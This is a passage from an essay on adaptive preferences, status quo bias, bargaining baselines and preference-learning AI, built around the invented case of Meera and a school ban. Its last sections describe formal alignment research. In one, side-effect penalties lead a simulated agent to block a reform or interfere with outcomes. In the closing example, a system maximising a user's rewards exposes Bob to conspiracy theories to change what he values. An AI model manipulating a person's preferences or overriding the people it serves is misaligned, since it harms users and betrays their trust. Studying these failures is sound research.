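As Breakey explains it, Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse her preference if she examined it. How she acquired it matters less. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. Being stopped from playing would be a loss to her, however badly her parents behaved.

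Breakey also thinks that writers on adaptive preferences have run together several different changes. He distinguishes five, which might sound like this in Meera's case:

| Change | What Meera might say | Does she still want to go? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | "I'd like to go, but it would be wrong." | Yes |
| Resignation | "I'd like to go, but what I want doesn't matter." | Yes |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting to go made me miserable, so I stopped." | No |
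| Sour grapes | "School is no use to anyone." | No |
| Emotional habit | "All I can think of is how cold the classrooms were." | Yes, underneath |

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the Stoics and Epicureans. Wanting what we can't get leads to disappointment and worry, and it puts us in the power of whoever can give or withhold it. The Stoic Epictetus advised that anyone who wishes to be free should want nothing that depends on other people. Elster exempted only deliberate character planning from his criticism of adaptive preferences. Breakey replies that someone who burns photographs of an old lover, or tells himself to grow up, is also shaping his own ends, though less methodically than a Stoic.

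Under this scheme, most of Nussbaum's and Sen's examples are cases of resignation. A utilitarian can count Vasanti's hatred of the beatings in full and reject her belief that it doesn't matter.

Bruckner's test works less well for people whose upbringing also shaped the standards they use when they reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband likes and moves to a new city for his job. When she does form interests of her own, she counts them as less important than his. She seems to have no doubts about any of this, so she would probably pass the test. Bruckner could accept that result, but then her endorsement of her preferences wouldn't reassure anyone who was already worried about her.

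Hellenistic adaptation is also justified only while the circumstances behind it last. Meera had a good reason to stop wanting school while it was shut, but that reason ended when the school reopened, even if she still had no interest in going. Breakey can say that an adaptation based on wrong information would not survive reflection, which covers the time before she learns of the reopening. He also limits what adapted preferences can justify. They give a person real reasons to consent to or refuse something that is going to happen to her, but they are poor grounds for distributing opportunities to others. Although it may have been wise for Meera to give up on school, it does not follow that her daughter should go without it. An AI system would make this mistake if it learned what girls in the town want from thousands of women like Meera and advised her daughter accordingly.

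### Whether the history matters

If some adaptive preferences are harmless and others are not, perhaps adaptation isn't what makes the bad ones bad. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that a preference's adaptive origin gives no independent reason to think that satisfying it fails to benefit the person.

A neighbour of Meera's also gives study a 4 and housework a 6, but she grew up with the school open to her. If housework is good for the neighbour, why would the same life be worse for Meera, who wants it just as much? If the answer is that Meera doesn't know what the school offers, or would change her mind if she thought about it, then the problem is ignorance or lack of thought, which would be just as much of a problem for the neighbour.

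This seems right about what makes a life go well, so history matters only as evidence. Someone who knows about the ban has a reason to check whether Meera is missing something, and has no such reason with the neighbour. Knowing the history matters most to an observer who otherwise sees only the two women's ratings, because those are identical.

A preference's history may matter for consent as well as for benefit. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew asks when a preference formed under unjust pressure can support valid consent. Suppose a friend offers you an ornament from her shelf and sincerely wants you to have it, but she is so generous because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong to take it. He has similar doubts about a patient who agrees to a very risky operation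 because everyone around her has taught her that only productive lives have value. Generosity is admirable and people may value work as much as they like, so the doubt has to come from how these preferences formed.

His third case is Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and society. After Holt has looked after the child, games that once seemed dull and repetitive seem part of forming a bond. If Holt agrees to a second child, Pettigrew counts the consent as fully effective, although the pressure was unjust here too. The threat of punishment left the friend little room to decide what to prefer, and the patient had room but no access to other ways of thinking. Holt, by contrast, was pushed into close contact with parenthood and then left to make up their own mind.

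If Pettigrew is right, Meera's two current ratings may deserve different treatment. Her 6 for housework could have come from years of paying attention to it, much as Holt's view of parenthood did. Her 4 for study could not have formed that way, because she had no contact with the school during those years. If she reached it because her family punished her for mentioning school, or because everyone said that girls couldn't learn, the 4 is much weaker grounds for consent.

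Holt's case may be more ambiguous than it looks, however. Parents cannot undo having a child, so they have a strong motive to find the good in it. We would expect them to see dull games as bonding whether they were paying careful attention or making the best of things. Pettigrew mentions that people rationalise their decisions afterwards, but he offers no way to tell the two apart.

### Flourishing instead of autonomy

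The philosopher Serene Khader thinks we should not identify adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy. According to a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing and that the person formed in conditions that do not support such flourishing. The definition also requires us to believe that the person might change the preference if they examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

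The first two conditions exclude many preferences. Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that an oppressed woman who prefers pineapple to mango has no adaptive preference on this account, because eating pineapple does her no harm. Neither does a comfortable person who risks his life in extreme sports. Meera is a borderline case, because her preference for housework may be compatible with basic flourishing if she learned to read before the ban, but probably isn't if she can't read. The third condition makes the diagnosis depend on a prediction. If we have good reason to think Meera would still give study a 4 after a term at the school, her preference is not adaptive in Khader's sense, however bad the ban was.

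Khader has several reasons for not defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. Such a definition blames a woman's own thinking for her preferences and implies that she reflects less than other people, which Khader calls an unwarranted empirical assumption. It also makes many harmless preferences suspect, since few people have thought hard about most of what they want. Defining autonomy so that it requires particular values would be no better, because aid workers might then urge women to abandon their existing values. Khader would rather they worked out with the women what flourishing requires.

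The review objects that some of this reasoning draws a factual conclusion from moral premises. It may be wrong to tell people to abandon parts of their culture, but that does not show that their preferences are autonomous. The objection is fair, though Khader could rely on the weaker claim that an aid agency can recognize that a woman is malnourished and help her without first deciding whether she is autonomous.

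She also identifies three mistakes that outsiders make. One is to "psychologise the structural", which means treating a choice between bad options as a sign of what someone really wants. Baber accuses Nussbaum of making this mistake about Jayamma.

They also overlook trade-offs. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband. If she refused, she could lose his income and her physical safety, but an outsider might conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself. The reviewer finds the example odd, because the woman could be trying to survive, and dying of HIV later is better than dying of hunger or assault now. On either reading, teaching her to respect herself wouldn't address her reasons for taking the risk.

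Finally, outsiders mistake difference for deprivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women say this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety it signifies and their standing among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Their case shows how the mistakes can overlap, since an outsider who sees only an unfamiliar way of life will also miss that the women accept its limits in return for things they value.

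Khader accepts that a rational choice can still come from an adaptive preference, and says that outsiders should then change only the conditions under which the choice was made. The reviewer asks why we should call the preference adaptive if the woman has simply chosen under bad conditions. Baber would presumably ask the same.

Philosophers also disagree about women who stay with violent partners. Marilyn Friedman argues that such a woman can remain autonomous if she has thought about her choice and rejected the alternatives. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues (2024) gave lay people a story about a woman who endures domestic violence, and varied its cultural setting. They asked whether her attitudes were adaptive, whether they were rational, free and a reflection of her identity, what she ought to do, and who was to blame.

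Participants often thought the woman had adapted, yet tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and truly hers. Many lay people apparently see no conflict between adaptation and agency, which is closer to Khader's view than to Elster's. Gender and political orientation affected the answers, but the cultural setting did not. Some participants tended to blame the woman. Popular opinion is not evidence of what she wants or what would be good for her. But people much like these participants supply the ratings that train reward models, so who does the rating could affect what an assistant says to a woman in her position.

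### Disability

Disability is the hardest case for the theory. Begon begins with growing evidence that disabled people rate their lives about as highly as other people do. Researchers call this the "disability paradox" because non-disabled people find it so surprising. Many disabled people also refuse cures. Anyone who accepts the argument about Jayamma could reply that disabled people have made the best of a misfortune, so their contentment is poor evidence of whether disability is a misfortune.

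If the only reason for doubting their reports is the belief that disability is a misfortune, this explanation is circular, because that belief is what they dispute. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a related charge against the capability approach. If bodily health is a basic good and disability is the lack of it, then a disabled life can't be as good as an otherwise similar one, and nothing a disabled person says will count against this. Barnes warns that misapplied talk of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". (Begon doubts that the capability approach has to rate disability so low.)

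Elster's tests give some support to the disabled people here. Someone who turns down a cure is free to do otherwise, so necessity is a poor explanation of her preference. Elster also gives extra weight to people who have learned from both of the lives they compare, which favors someone who went blind at thirty over a sighted person who dreads blindness. Neither test does much to support a person born with an incurable condition, but it would be odd to distrust her for that reason alone, since most non-disabled people have never tried the alternative either.

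If authorities believe every report of contentment, Begon notes, they may fail to recognise mistreatment that nobody complains about. Barnes therefore keeps a test for unreliable preferences, which is whether there is a clear disconnect between the preference and the rest of a person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. The test would flag the preferences of many battered women. Begon replies that it would miss women who have absorbed milder forms of sexism and feel no conflict, and that people (new parents, for example) also get stressed by things they are right to prefer.

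Begon proposes asking what we want to use the preference for. Some preferences are a poor guide to a person's well-being because they result from covert influence in Colburn's sense. Begon's example is a woman who lost interest in science because a sexist teacher kept undermining her. Other preferences are a poor guide to what a person is owed. A disabled student may decide against university because universities treat disabled people badly. She is right about her interests as things stand, and she would like to go to an accessible university if one existed. It would still be absurd to conclude from her decision that nobody owes her one.

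A preference can also have only the other kind of unreliability. A deaf person might have lost interest in music through influences they would reject, but Begon does not think justice requires the state to provide every kind of aesthetic experience. Begon adds that nearly everyone has some preferences that depend on hidden causes, so finding one in a disabled person does not insult that person's ability to reason.

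This removes much of the threat of silencing. We can believe a wheelchair user who says that her life is good and still build a ramp. A conflict remains when someone has thoroughly absorbed the idea that university is "not for people like them". Begon accepts that such a person may know her own interests, given her present values, but would not let her opinion decide what she is entitled to, and that person may still feel ignored.

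### Before discounting a preference

Before setting aside someone's preference, an AI system would first need information about what her options are and whether she believes they are available to her. Vasanti had a way out and didn't know it. An option can also be formally open to someone who couldn't see herself taking it. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo, whose account Begon discusses, requires alternatives to be "live" in this sense, given the person's current values and ambitions. For example, a school full of twelve-year-olds may be open to Meera but not be a live option for her.

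The system would also need to know what consequences come with each option. If Meera turns down the school because her family would punish her, her refusal is little evidence of whether she wants to study. An assistant could help her more by finding her somewhere safe to stay than by trying to make study sound more attractive.

The AI would also need to know when Meera's ratings changed, what she had experienced by then, and whether anyone had threatened or misled her. A conversation about school fees is unlikely to reveal this, and Meera may not know all of it. She may also prefer not to tell a machine.

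Even with good information, the diagnosis will be uncertain, and how much harm an error does depends on what we count. Suppose there is a probability p that Meera's preferences have adapted and her first ratings are still the right measure. If so, leaving her at home makes her worse off by 5. If not, steering her into school makes her worse off by 2. School then has the higher expected value when p is above 2/7, the same threshold as for the weighted average of her two sets of ratings. If p is between 2/7 and 1/2, the assistant would overrule a grown woman because of a diagnosis that it thinks is probably wrong.

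That is because the calculation leaves out the harm of being overruled. Suppose overruling Meera when she was right about herself does her another 5 units of harm. The assistant must then be more than 7/12 (about 58%) sure of the diagnosis. But perhaps overruling her does that harm whether or not the diagnosis is correct, because it is her life. Then p would have to be greater than 1, so no amount of evidence about her past would be enough.

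Telling Meera that the school has reopened doesn't overrule her, and it does her very little harm if her 4 turns out to be a settled judgement. Bringing it up repeatedly could do more. A deaf user who has to explain every week that she doesn't want a cochlear implant bears the burden of someone else's diagnosis, and she may reasonably stop telling the assistant what she does want.

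## The status quo as a starting point in law, economics and bargaining

Meera can lose out even if her preferences never adapt. Suppose she still gives study a 9 and tells everyone so. Officials who treat her present life as the neutral starting point will see opening the school as a favour to girls and keeping it shut as doing nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised this way of reasoning in American law.

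### Neutrality in law

In the 1905 case *Lochner v. New York*, the United States Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours a week, holding that it interfered with freedom of contract. Sunstein's 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy* argues that the justices treated the common law of property and contract, and the distribution of wealth that came with it, as part of nature. They therefore saw a law that helped bakers as taking sides, and thought the legislature would be neutral if it left them to bargain. Critics more often complain that the justices imposed their own economic views.

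But the law was already involved. A bakery owner could hold out for a seventy-hour week partly because the police would remove anyone who used his ovens without permission. The rule that protected his ovens may be a good one, but people made it and could have made a different one. Sunstein argued in *The Partial Constitution* (1993) that constitutional law still treated what people already had as neutral and any change to it as partisan.

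Scholars disagree about whether the justices thought this way. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, challenges Sunstein's history, including the claim that the Court was trying to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, concedes that his article was not a work of legal history but finds Bernstein's account incomplete. The argument about neutrality does not depend on what judges believed in 1905.

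A more serious worry is that a court could use Sunstein's argument to demand almost any reform. If every existing arrangement is partly the government's work, then leaving things alone needs as much justification as changing them. But the argument shows only that defenders of existing arrangements need a reason other than that the arrangements exist, not that the arrangements are unjust.

Sunstein argues in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986) and *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that the law helps to produce the preferences that people often cite in its defence. The law has to give each right to someone before anyone can ask who wants it, and people tend to value a right more once they hold it. Sunstein's *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (2017) applies the idea to environmental preferences, which depend on available opportunities, social norms and past consumption.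 For example, people in a town built around roads will probably prefer to drive, and officials may cite that preference when they build more roads. Similarly, when a ban keeps girls out of school, they grow up without schooling, and supporters then cite their lack of interest in it to defend the ban.

Sunstein concludes that governments may sometimes act against existing preferences, for instance when unjust conditions have produced them. Governments would still have to work out what people would have wanted under better conditions, which they can't learn from the existing preferences.

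### What people would pay

Economists often measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to get it. The alternative is willingness to accept, the least they would take to part with it. Both depend on how much money the person has, and the choice between them depends on whether the benefit already belongs to that person.

Suppose that every doubling of a woman's income improves her life by the same amount, and that a school place improves it by as much as one doubling. If she has 100 a month and no place, she would pay up to 50 for one. If she has 100 a month and the place, she would need another 100 to give it up. If the place costs 75 to provide, cost-benefit analysis counts against giving it to her if she lacks it, because 50 is less than 75, and against taking it away if she has it, because 100 is more than 75. The analysis favours whichever arrangement already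 exists, even though her preferences are consistent and don't change. A woman with 1,000 a month would pay up to 500, so the analysis favours her having the place whether or not she starts with it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used willingness to accept to estimate what American consumers gain from AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for money. They offered each person one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of users who would keep access at each price and took the area under it up to $500 as the average value, which came to $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July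 2026 at $183 billion, with more users than in March but a slightly lower value per user.

The March total is a poor guide to what a typical user gains. The median valuation was only about $11 a month, and if every user had that valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. The 12% who turned down even $500 account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, and would account for more if the researchers had not capped each valuation at $500.

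Wealth doesn't explain most of this estimate, whereas in the school example the high valuations would come from the rich. Income was only weakly related to valuation, and the relation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how people used the tools. This may be because the tools cost most people little or nothing.

The starting point matters more in other ways. The survey excluded people who had never used generative AI, so the total leaves out what a woman with no internet connection is missing. It also asked each user to give up the tools while everyone else kept them. An office worker whose employer now expects AI-assisted work might demand $300 to go without them for a month, yet still prefer that nobody had them. People who used AI for work did value access about $9 a month more than other users did, though many of them may simply find it useful. Brynjolfsson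 and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out effects such as digital addiction and lost expertise.

In a smaller survey in late 2024, the median was 52 cents. The tools have improved a lot since then, which probably explains much of the rise. But people have also built their work and habits around them, and willingness to accept counts the value of a better tool and the difficulty of doing without a familiar one as the same kind of gain.

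### When everyone gains

Bargaining theory makes it easy to calculate the effect of a starting point. Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it, and that each of them values every unit equally. If they don't agree, they get d₁ and d₂ instead. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions pick out a single division (x, y), the one that maximises the product of the two gains:

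(x − d₁)(y − d₂), where x + y = 100.

With equal valuations like these, each person gets their fallback plus half of what is left. If both would otherwise get nothing, they split the 100 equally. If the status quo gives them 50 and 10, the product is (x − 50)(90 − x), which is largest when x is 70.

| What they get without a deal | Nash division | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 each |
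| 50 and 10 | 70 and 30 | 20 each |
| 60 and 0 | 80 and 20 | 20 each |

In the second row, everyone gains. The poorer person's amount triples, while the richer person's rises by only 40%, so a mediator could honestly present the deal as good news for the poor. But whether 70–30 is fair depends on how the two came to start with 50 and 10. If the first person saved while the second gambled, it may be fair. If the first person's family seized land from the second's, the deal lets the first person keep the proceeds and divides only the new gains. Each person gains 20 under either history, so we can't tell from the gains which one applies.

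The third row shows how the stronger party can gain by changing the starting point before bargaining begins. If it first takes another 10 from the weaker party, it ends up with 80 instead of 70 and can still say that the deal benefited both of them.

Equal gains also preserve the gap. If 70 and 30 become next year's fallback, and there is then 140 to share, the two parties get 90 and 50. The gap is still 40, as at the start, although the ratio has fallen from 5:1 to less than 2:1. Whether the deals have entrenched the weaker party's disadvantage depends partly on whether the gap, the ratio or the amount that party has matters most. The amount may matter most for buying food, but the gap matters for outbidding a neighbour for a house.

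There is still a case for 70–30. The first person has no reason to accept an equal split, which would give them only the 50 they already have. A mediator who insisted on it might get no deal, leaving the second person with 10 instead of 30. An AI mediator could recommend 70–30 as the best available agreement without calling it fair. Developers also have to choose a starting point when they program a baseline into an AI agent.

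### A test for status quo bias

People sometimes defend the status quo only because it is the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable service. An official who consulted either group would conclude that that group already had roughly the right service.

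Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks that raising it would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby. Most possible levels are not, so without an explanation we have reason to suspect bias.

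Suppose a town gives girls 20 of its 100 school places, and an official opposes raising this to 30. If he also opposes cutting it to 10, he should explain to the girls why 20 is better than either alternative. If he would gladly cut it to 10, he passes the reversal test, because the test detects attachment to the present level but not prejudice against girls.

He might answer that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to address this reply. Suppose a flood is about to reduce the girls' places for several years, and the town starts an evening class to make up for them. When the flooded classrooms reopen, should the town close the evening class to get back to 20? If not, there is a case for having more than 20 places even without a flood. By keeping the class, the official would accept the disruption of having more girls at school, since that comes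 when the classrooms reopen. He could still object that the town had already paid to set up the class, so keeping it was cheaper than starting it would have been without the flood. The test is therefore more convincing when the first step costs little.

Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to redistribution, arguing that someone who opposes both more and less of it should explain why the present amount is optimal. They note an exception for a person with an average level of welfare. Moving her either up or down makes society less equal, so someone who values equality has a good reason to oppose both. The test is also less decisive for large changes, so it suits the number of school places better than the ban itself.

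### Measuring progress when preferences change

The reversal test relies on people's judgements of what would be better, and those may shift with their circumstances. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) argues that we can still measure progress by what people prefer. He uses "adaptive preferences" more broadly than Elster, for people's general tendency to value a situation more when they are in it. So if someone in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will certainly still prefer Paris after she has lived there.

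A person may prefer A when she has A and B when she has B, so it seems we can only advise her to keep what she has. Von Weizsäcker's answer is to look for a series of smaller changes, each of which she welcomes given her preferences at the time.

In an invented example, each weekly day of school adds 2 to the value of Meera's life as she would eventually judge it, while a sudden change of n days subtracts n² because of the disruption. From home, she would refuse a jump to four days, because 8 − 16 = −8. If she already attended four days, she would refuse to go back home, because −8 − 16 = −24. But from home she would accept one day, because 2 − 1 = +1. Once she is used to that, a second day is also worth +1, and she can reach four days this way, welcoming every step. She would not go back home gradually, because dropping even one day is worth −2 − 1 = −3. In this sense, school is better for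 her than home, and we can conclude this without deciding whether her preferences at home or at school were the right ones.

Von Weizsäcker proves that this kind of comparison is consistent under certain conditions. If preferences are adaptive, a series of improvements never leads back to where it began. The converse also holds, and a fixed scale then ranks bundles of goods by which can be reached from which. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) contrasts this with "anti-adaptive" preferences, which make people value most what they have just given up. Such people can end up back where they started while feeling better off at every step, much like Elster's trader, who kept swapping and ended up with less of both goods.

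The proof assumes, among other things, that preferences are continuous and that more of every good is always better. Von Weizsäcker gives a case in which it fails. A person who has A likes B best, but once they have B they like C best, and once they have C they like A best. These preferences can be adaptive in his sense and still lead the person from A to B to C and back to A. This limits how far the theory applies to Meera, since ways of life such as marriage or running a household don't always come in small, adjustable amounts.

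Another limitation is that she could get stuck. If one day a week at school is too little to follow the lessons, the first step leaves her worse off by 1, so she refuses it and never reaches the better ones. Von Weizsäcker accepts that where people end up may depend on where they started, and that they may settle for what is only the best option nearby. Disadvantage could then last even though nobody ever turned down an available improvement.

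He also concludes that majority voting leads to stagnation, because majorities tend to vote for what they have. In a market, entrepreneurs can introduce things that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they have them. This may be true of many products, but if later approval is the test, even the ban on girls' schooling was an improvement, since Meera came to prefer staying at home. The series of small steps is a better argument, because she accepts each step before it happens.

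*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) adds that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. The point about stability is plausible, since a country would be hard to govern if its citizens always wanted a different constitution. The point about legitimacy is less convincing, because if Sunstein is right that laws help produce the preferences that support them, an unjust law could gain the same support by lasting long enough.

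### What can be said for the status quo

People make plans around the rules they live under. They train for jobs, buy houses and have children assuming the rules won't change overnight, and changing them can hurt people even if the new rules are better. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that protecting such expectations was one of the main purposes of law. But the people who voice their expectations most loudly tend to be those who were doing well. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament granted the slave owners £20 million for their losses and gave the enslaved people nothing. If the status quo is the baseline, the owners lost property and the enslaved gained their freedom, so only the owners seem to need compensation. Settled expectations may be a good reason to phase in a reform or to help the people it hurts, but they don't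 establish who was entitled to what in the first place.

Change also takes effort. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which hardly anyone doubts is better than American units, but which may still not be worth the effort and expense of switching. They add that people easily exaggerate the burden of a transition, which comes once, while the benefits continue. That is true for a society, but less so for an individual. If Meera is sixty, several hard years of catching up may outweigh everything she would gain from school, while her granddaughter would have decades to benefit.

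Risk is another good reason for caution when a change might bring a small gain or a large loss. It matters most for poor people, because a family without savings may not survive a bad year. Refusing a promising but uncertain offer can be sensible for them. But their caution comes from having no savings, so an outsider who could insure them against a bad year should not conclude from a refusal that they prefer things as they are.

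People usually know their own situation better than any alternative, and von Weizsäcker suggests that this difference in information explains some resistance to change. Reformers may know the new arrangement well but have little idea of what the old one depends on, such as who looks after the children while their mothers work. This is a reason to try changes on a small scale and ask the people affected. It is less clear how much their familiarity with the present should count, partly because people may talk themselves into liking what they can't escape, a possibility psychologists have tested in experiments.

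Finally, the need for Meera's consent is a reason not to rearrange her life without asking her, but it can hardly justify keeping a ban that was imposed without her consent. An AI assistant could count the schooling she missed as a loss, whatever she now thinks of it, and would still need her agreement before applying for a place in her name.

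## Formal models of AI that learns from current preferences

Following Sen, Gabriel worries that preference data may be compromised because people who have had few opportunities may want less, mistakenly believing that they are entitled to no more. He adds that people have preferences about how others live. A system that learned from everyone in Meera's town would pick up both her own 4 for study and her family's wish to keep her at home. Gabriel argues that more data of this kind would not help, because what people choose doesn't settle what an AI ought to do.

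This shows that a preference-based system could preserve disadvantage, but when it would do so depends on its design. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed an influential design in which a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Preference-based systems could preserve Meera's disadvantage in four ways. They could try to satisfy preferences that have already adapted, mistake her circumstances for her preferences, avoid changing her circumstances, or change her preferences because that is easier.

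### Aiming at adapted preferences

Suppose an assistant values a set of options F by the best option in it, so that V(F) is the highest rating Meera gives to anything in F. While the school is shut, she has only housework. By her first ratings, opening the school raises V from 4 to 9. By her second ratings, V stays at 6 because she would not go. The assistant then assigns no value to opening the school, so any drawback is a reason to leave it shut.

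The effect builds up over time. Suppose 100 girls start with Meera's first ratings, and in each year of the ban a tenth of those who still want to go to school switch to her second ratings. Reopening the school is worth 5 points to each girl who still wants to go and nothing to the others, and it takes resources worth 200 points. After t years of the ban, the total benefit of reopening is 500 × 0.9ᵗ points, which is 215 after eight years and 194 after nine. A system that adds up the girls' current ratings would therefore reopen the school after eight years or less, but if the authorities kept the ban going for nine years, the system would then continue it.

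The AI would reopen the school if reopening cost little, or if enough girls kept their first ratings. It would also reopen the school if the girls valued the choice itself. If each girl assigned 2.5 points to being free to go, whether or not she would go, reopening would always be worth at least 250 points. But a girl can stop caring about that freedom for the same reasons she stopped caring about school.

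### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed a way for robots to learn people's preferences without asking anyone, by looking at surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that somebody has been taking care not to knock it over. It learns little about whether anyone cares about the carpet, which would look much the same either way.

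For each candidate reward function θ, the method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over every past that ends in s₀.

It then favours the reward functions that make s₀ likely. Adding up every possible past is practical only in small grid worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) therefore trained models that simulate human actions backwards from the present. Their program could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state that the skill had produced.

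Suppose a program assigns equal probability to Meera's first and second ratings, then observes that she is at home. It models her choice between school and housework as partly random, as in the earlier model with β set to 1. If she were free to choose, she would be at home 0.7% of the time under her first ratings and 88% of the time under her second. If the program treats her as free, it therefore assigns a 99% probability to her preferring housework. If it accounts for the ban, her being at home is no evidence of her preference, so the probability stays at 50%. If it assigns a 50% chance to a ban, the probability rises to 65%.

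Observing more girls can help, provided the program accounts for the fact that a ban would affect all of them. Suppose it observes ten girls, all at home, and assumes that they have the same ratings. If they were free and preferred housework, roughly one in eight would still be at school, because people in this model sometimes choose the option they rate lower. Finding all ten at home therefore makes a ban more likely, and the probability the program assigns to the girls preferring housework falls from 65% to 56%. A program that never considers bans would put that probability at almost 100%.

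Shah and colleagues assume that the state of the world has "already been optimized for human preferences". In Meera's town, the authorities did most of the optimising. The method will entrench their choices if it treats those choices as the girls' preferences, but it need not do so if it models who was able to change what. The state of the world may also contain evidence that the girls want to read, since a schoolbook hidden under a mattress would be unlikely in a house where nobody did.

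### Penalising changes

The same assumption supports a common safety measure, which is to penalise a robot for side effects, measured against what would have happened without it. If people have arranged the world to suit themselves, the robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing, so the penalty seems sensible.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed a penalty of this kind in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019). Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent could get from state s to state x. It is γⁿ if that takes n steps, for some γ below 1, and zero if the agent can't get there. With N states in all and s′ as the baseline state, the penalty for being in s is

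d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent pays only for states that are harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.

There are three obvious baselines. The starting state is how things were when the agent began. The inaction baseline is how they would be now if it had never acted. The stepwise baseline is how they would be if it had done nothing in the latest step only. Suppose Meera's town has three possible states: the school is shut, the school is open but she can't read, or she can read. Opening or shutting the school takes one step, learning to read takes another, and she can't unlearn it. With γ = 0.9, the penalties are:

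| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban would have continued, but the assistant gets the school opened and Meera learns to read | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| The council reopens the school, the assistant leaves things alone, and Meera learns to read | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| The council is about to reopen the school, and the assistant blocks it | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

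(The starting-state and inaction figures apply once Meera can read, or would have been able to. The stepwise figures are for the step in which the school opens or the assistant blocks it.)

The penalty for her learning to read is ten times the penalty for blocking the reform, because once she can read, nobody can bring back the states in which she couldn't, whereas a blocked reform can still happen later. The penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the lost states back. Developers could give weight only to states that people value, but they would need somebody's ratings to do it.

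Suppose the assistant uses Meera's first ratings, so that her going to school is worth 5, and multiplies each penalty by k. With the starting-state baseline and k above 7.9, it blocks a reform the council has already agreed to. Krakovna and colleagues saw similar interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. But if the ban would otherwise continue, an assistant with the same k won't get the school opened, even if success is certain and Meera is desperate to go.

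The stepwise baseline is the most favourable to her. Once the school is open, she will learn to read without further help, so the assistant incurs no penalty for her reading. However, some versions project the effects of each step forward, and those would penalise the assistant for her reading at the moment the school opened. In general, these penalties entrench a disadvantage when it is part of the baseline, when ending it is hard to reverse, and when k is large. They do little harm to a reform already under way, unless the baseline is the starting state.

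### Changing the person instead

An assistant can also satisfy Meera by changing what she wants. Russell warned that systems built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy, and he co-wrote a paper that works this out formally. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts from the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events. An action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The same person can therefore score the same event differently when her θ changes, and the developers have to decide which score counts.

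In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Leaving him alone for three steps earns 30, while exposing him for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

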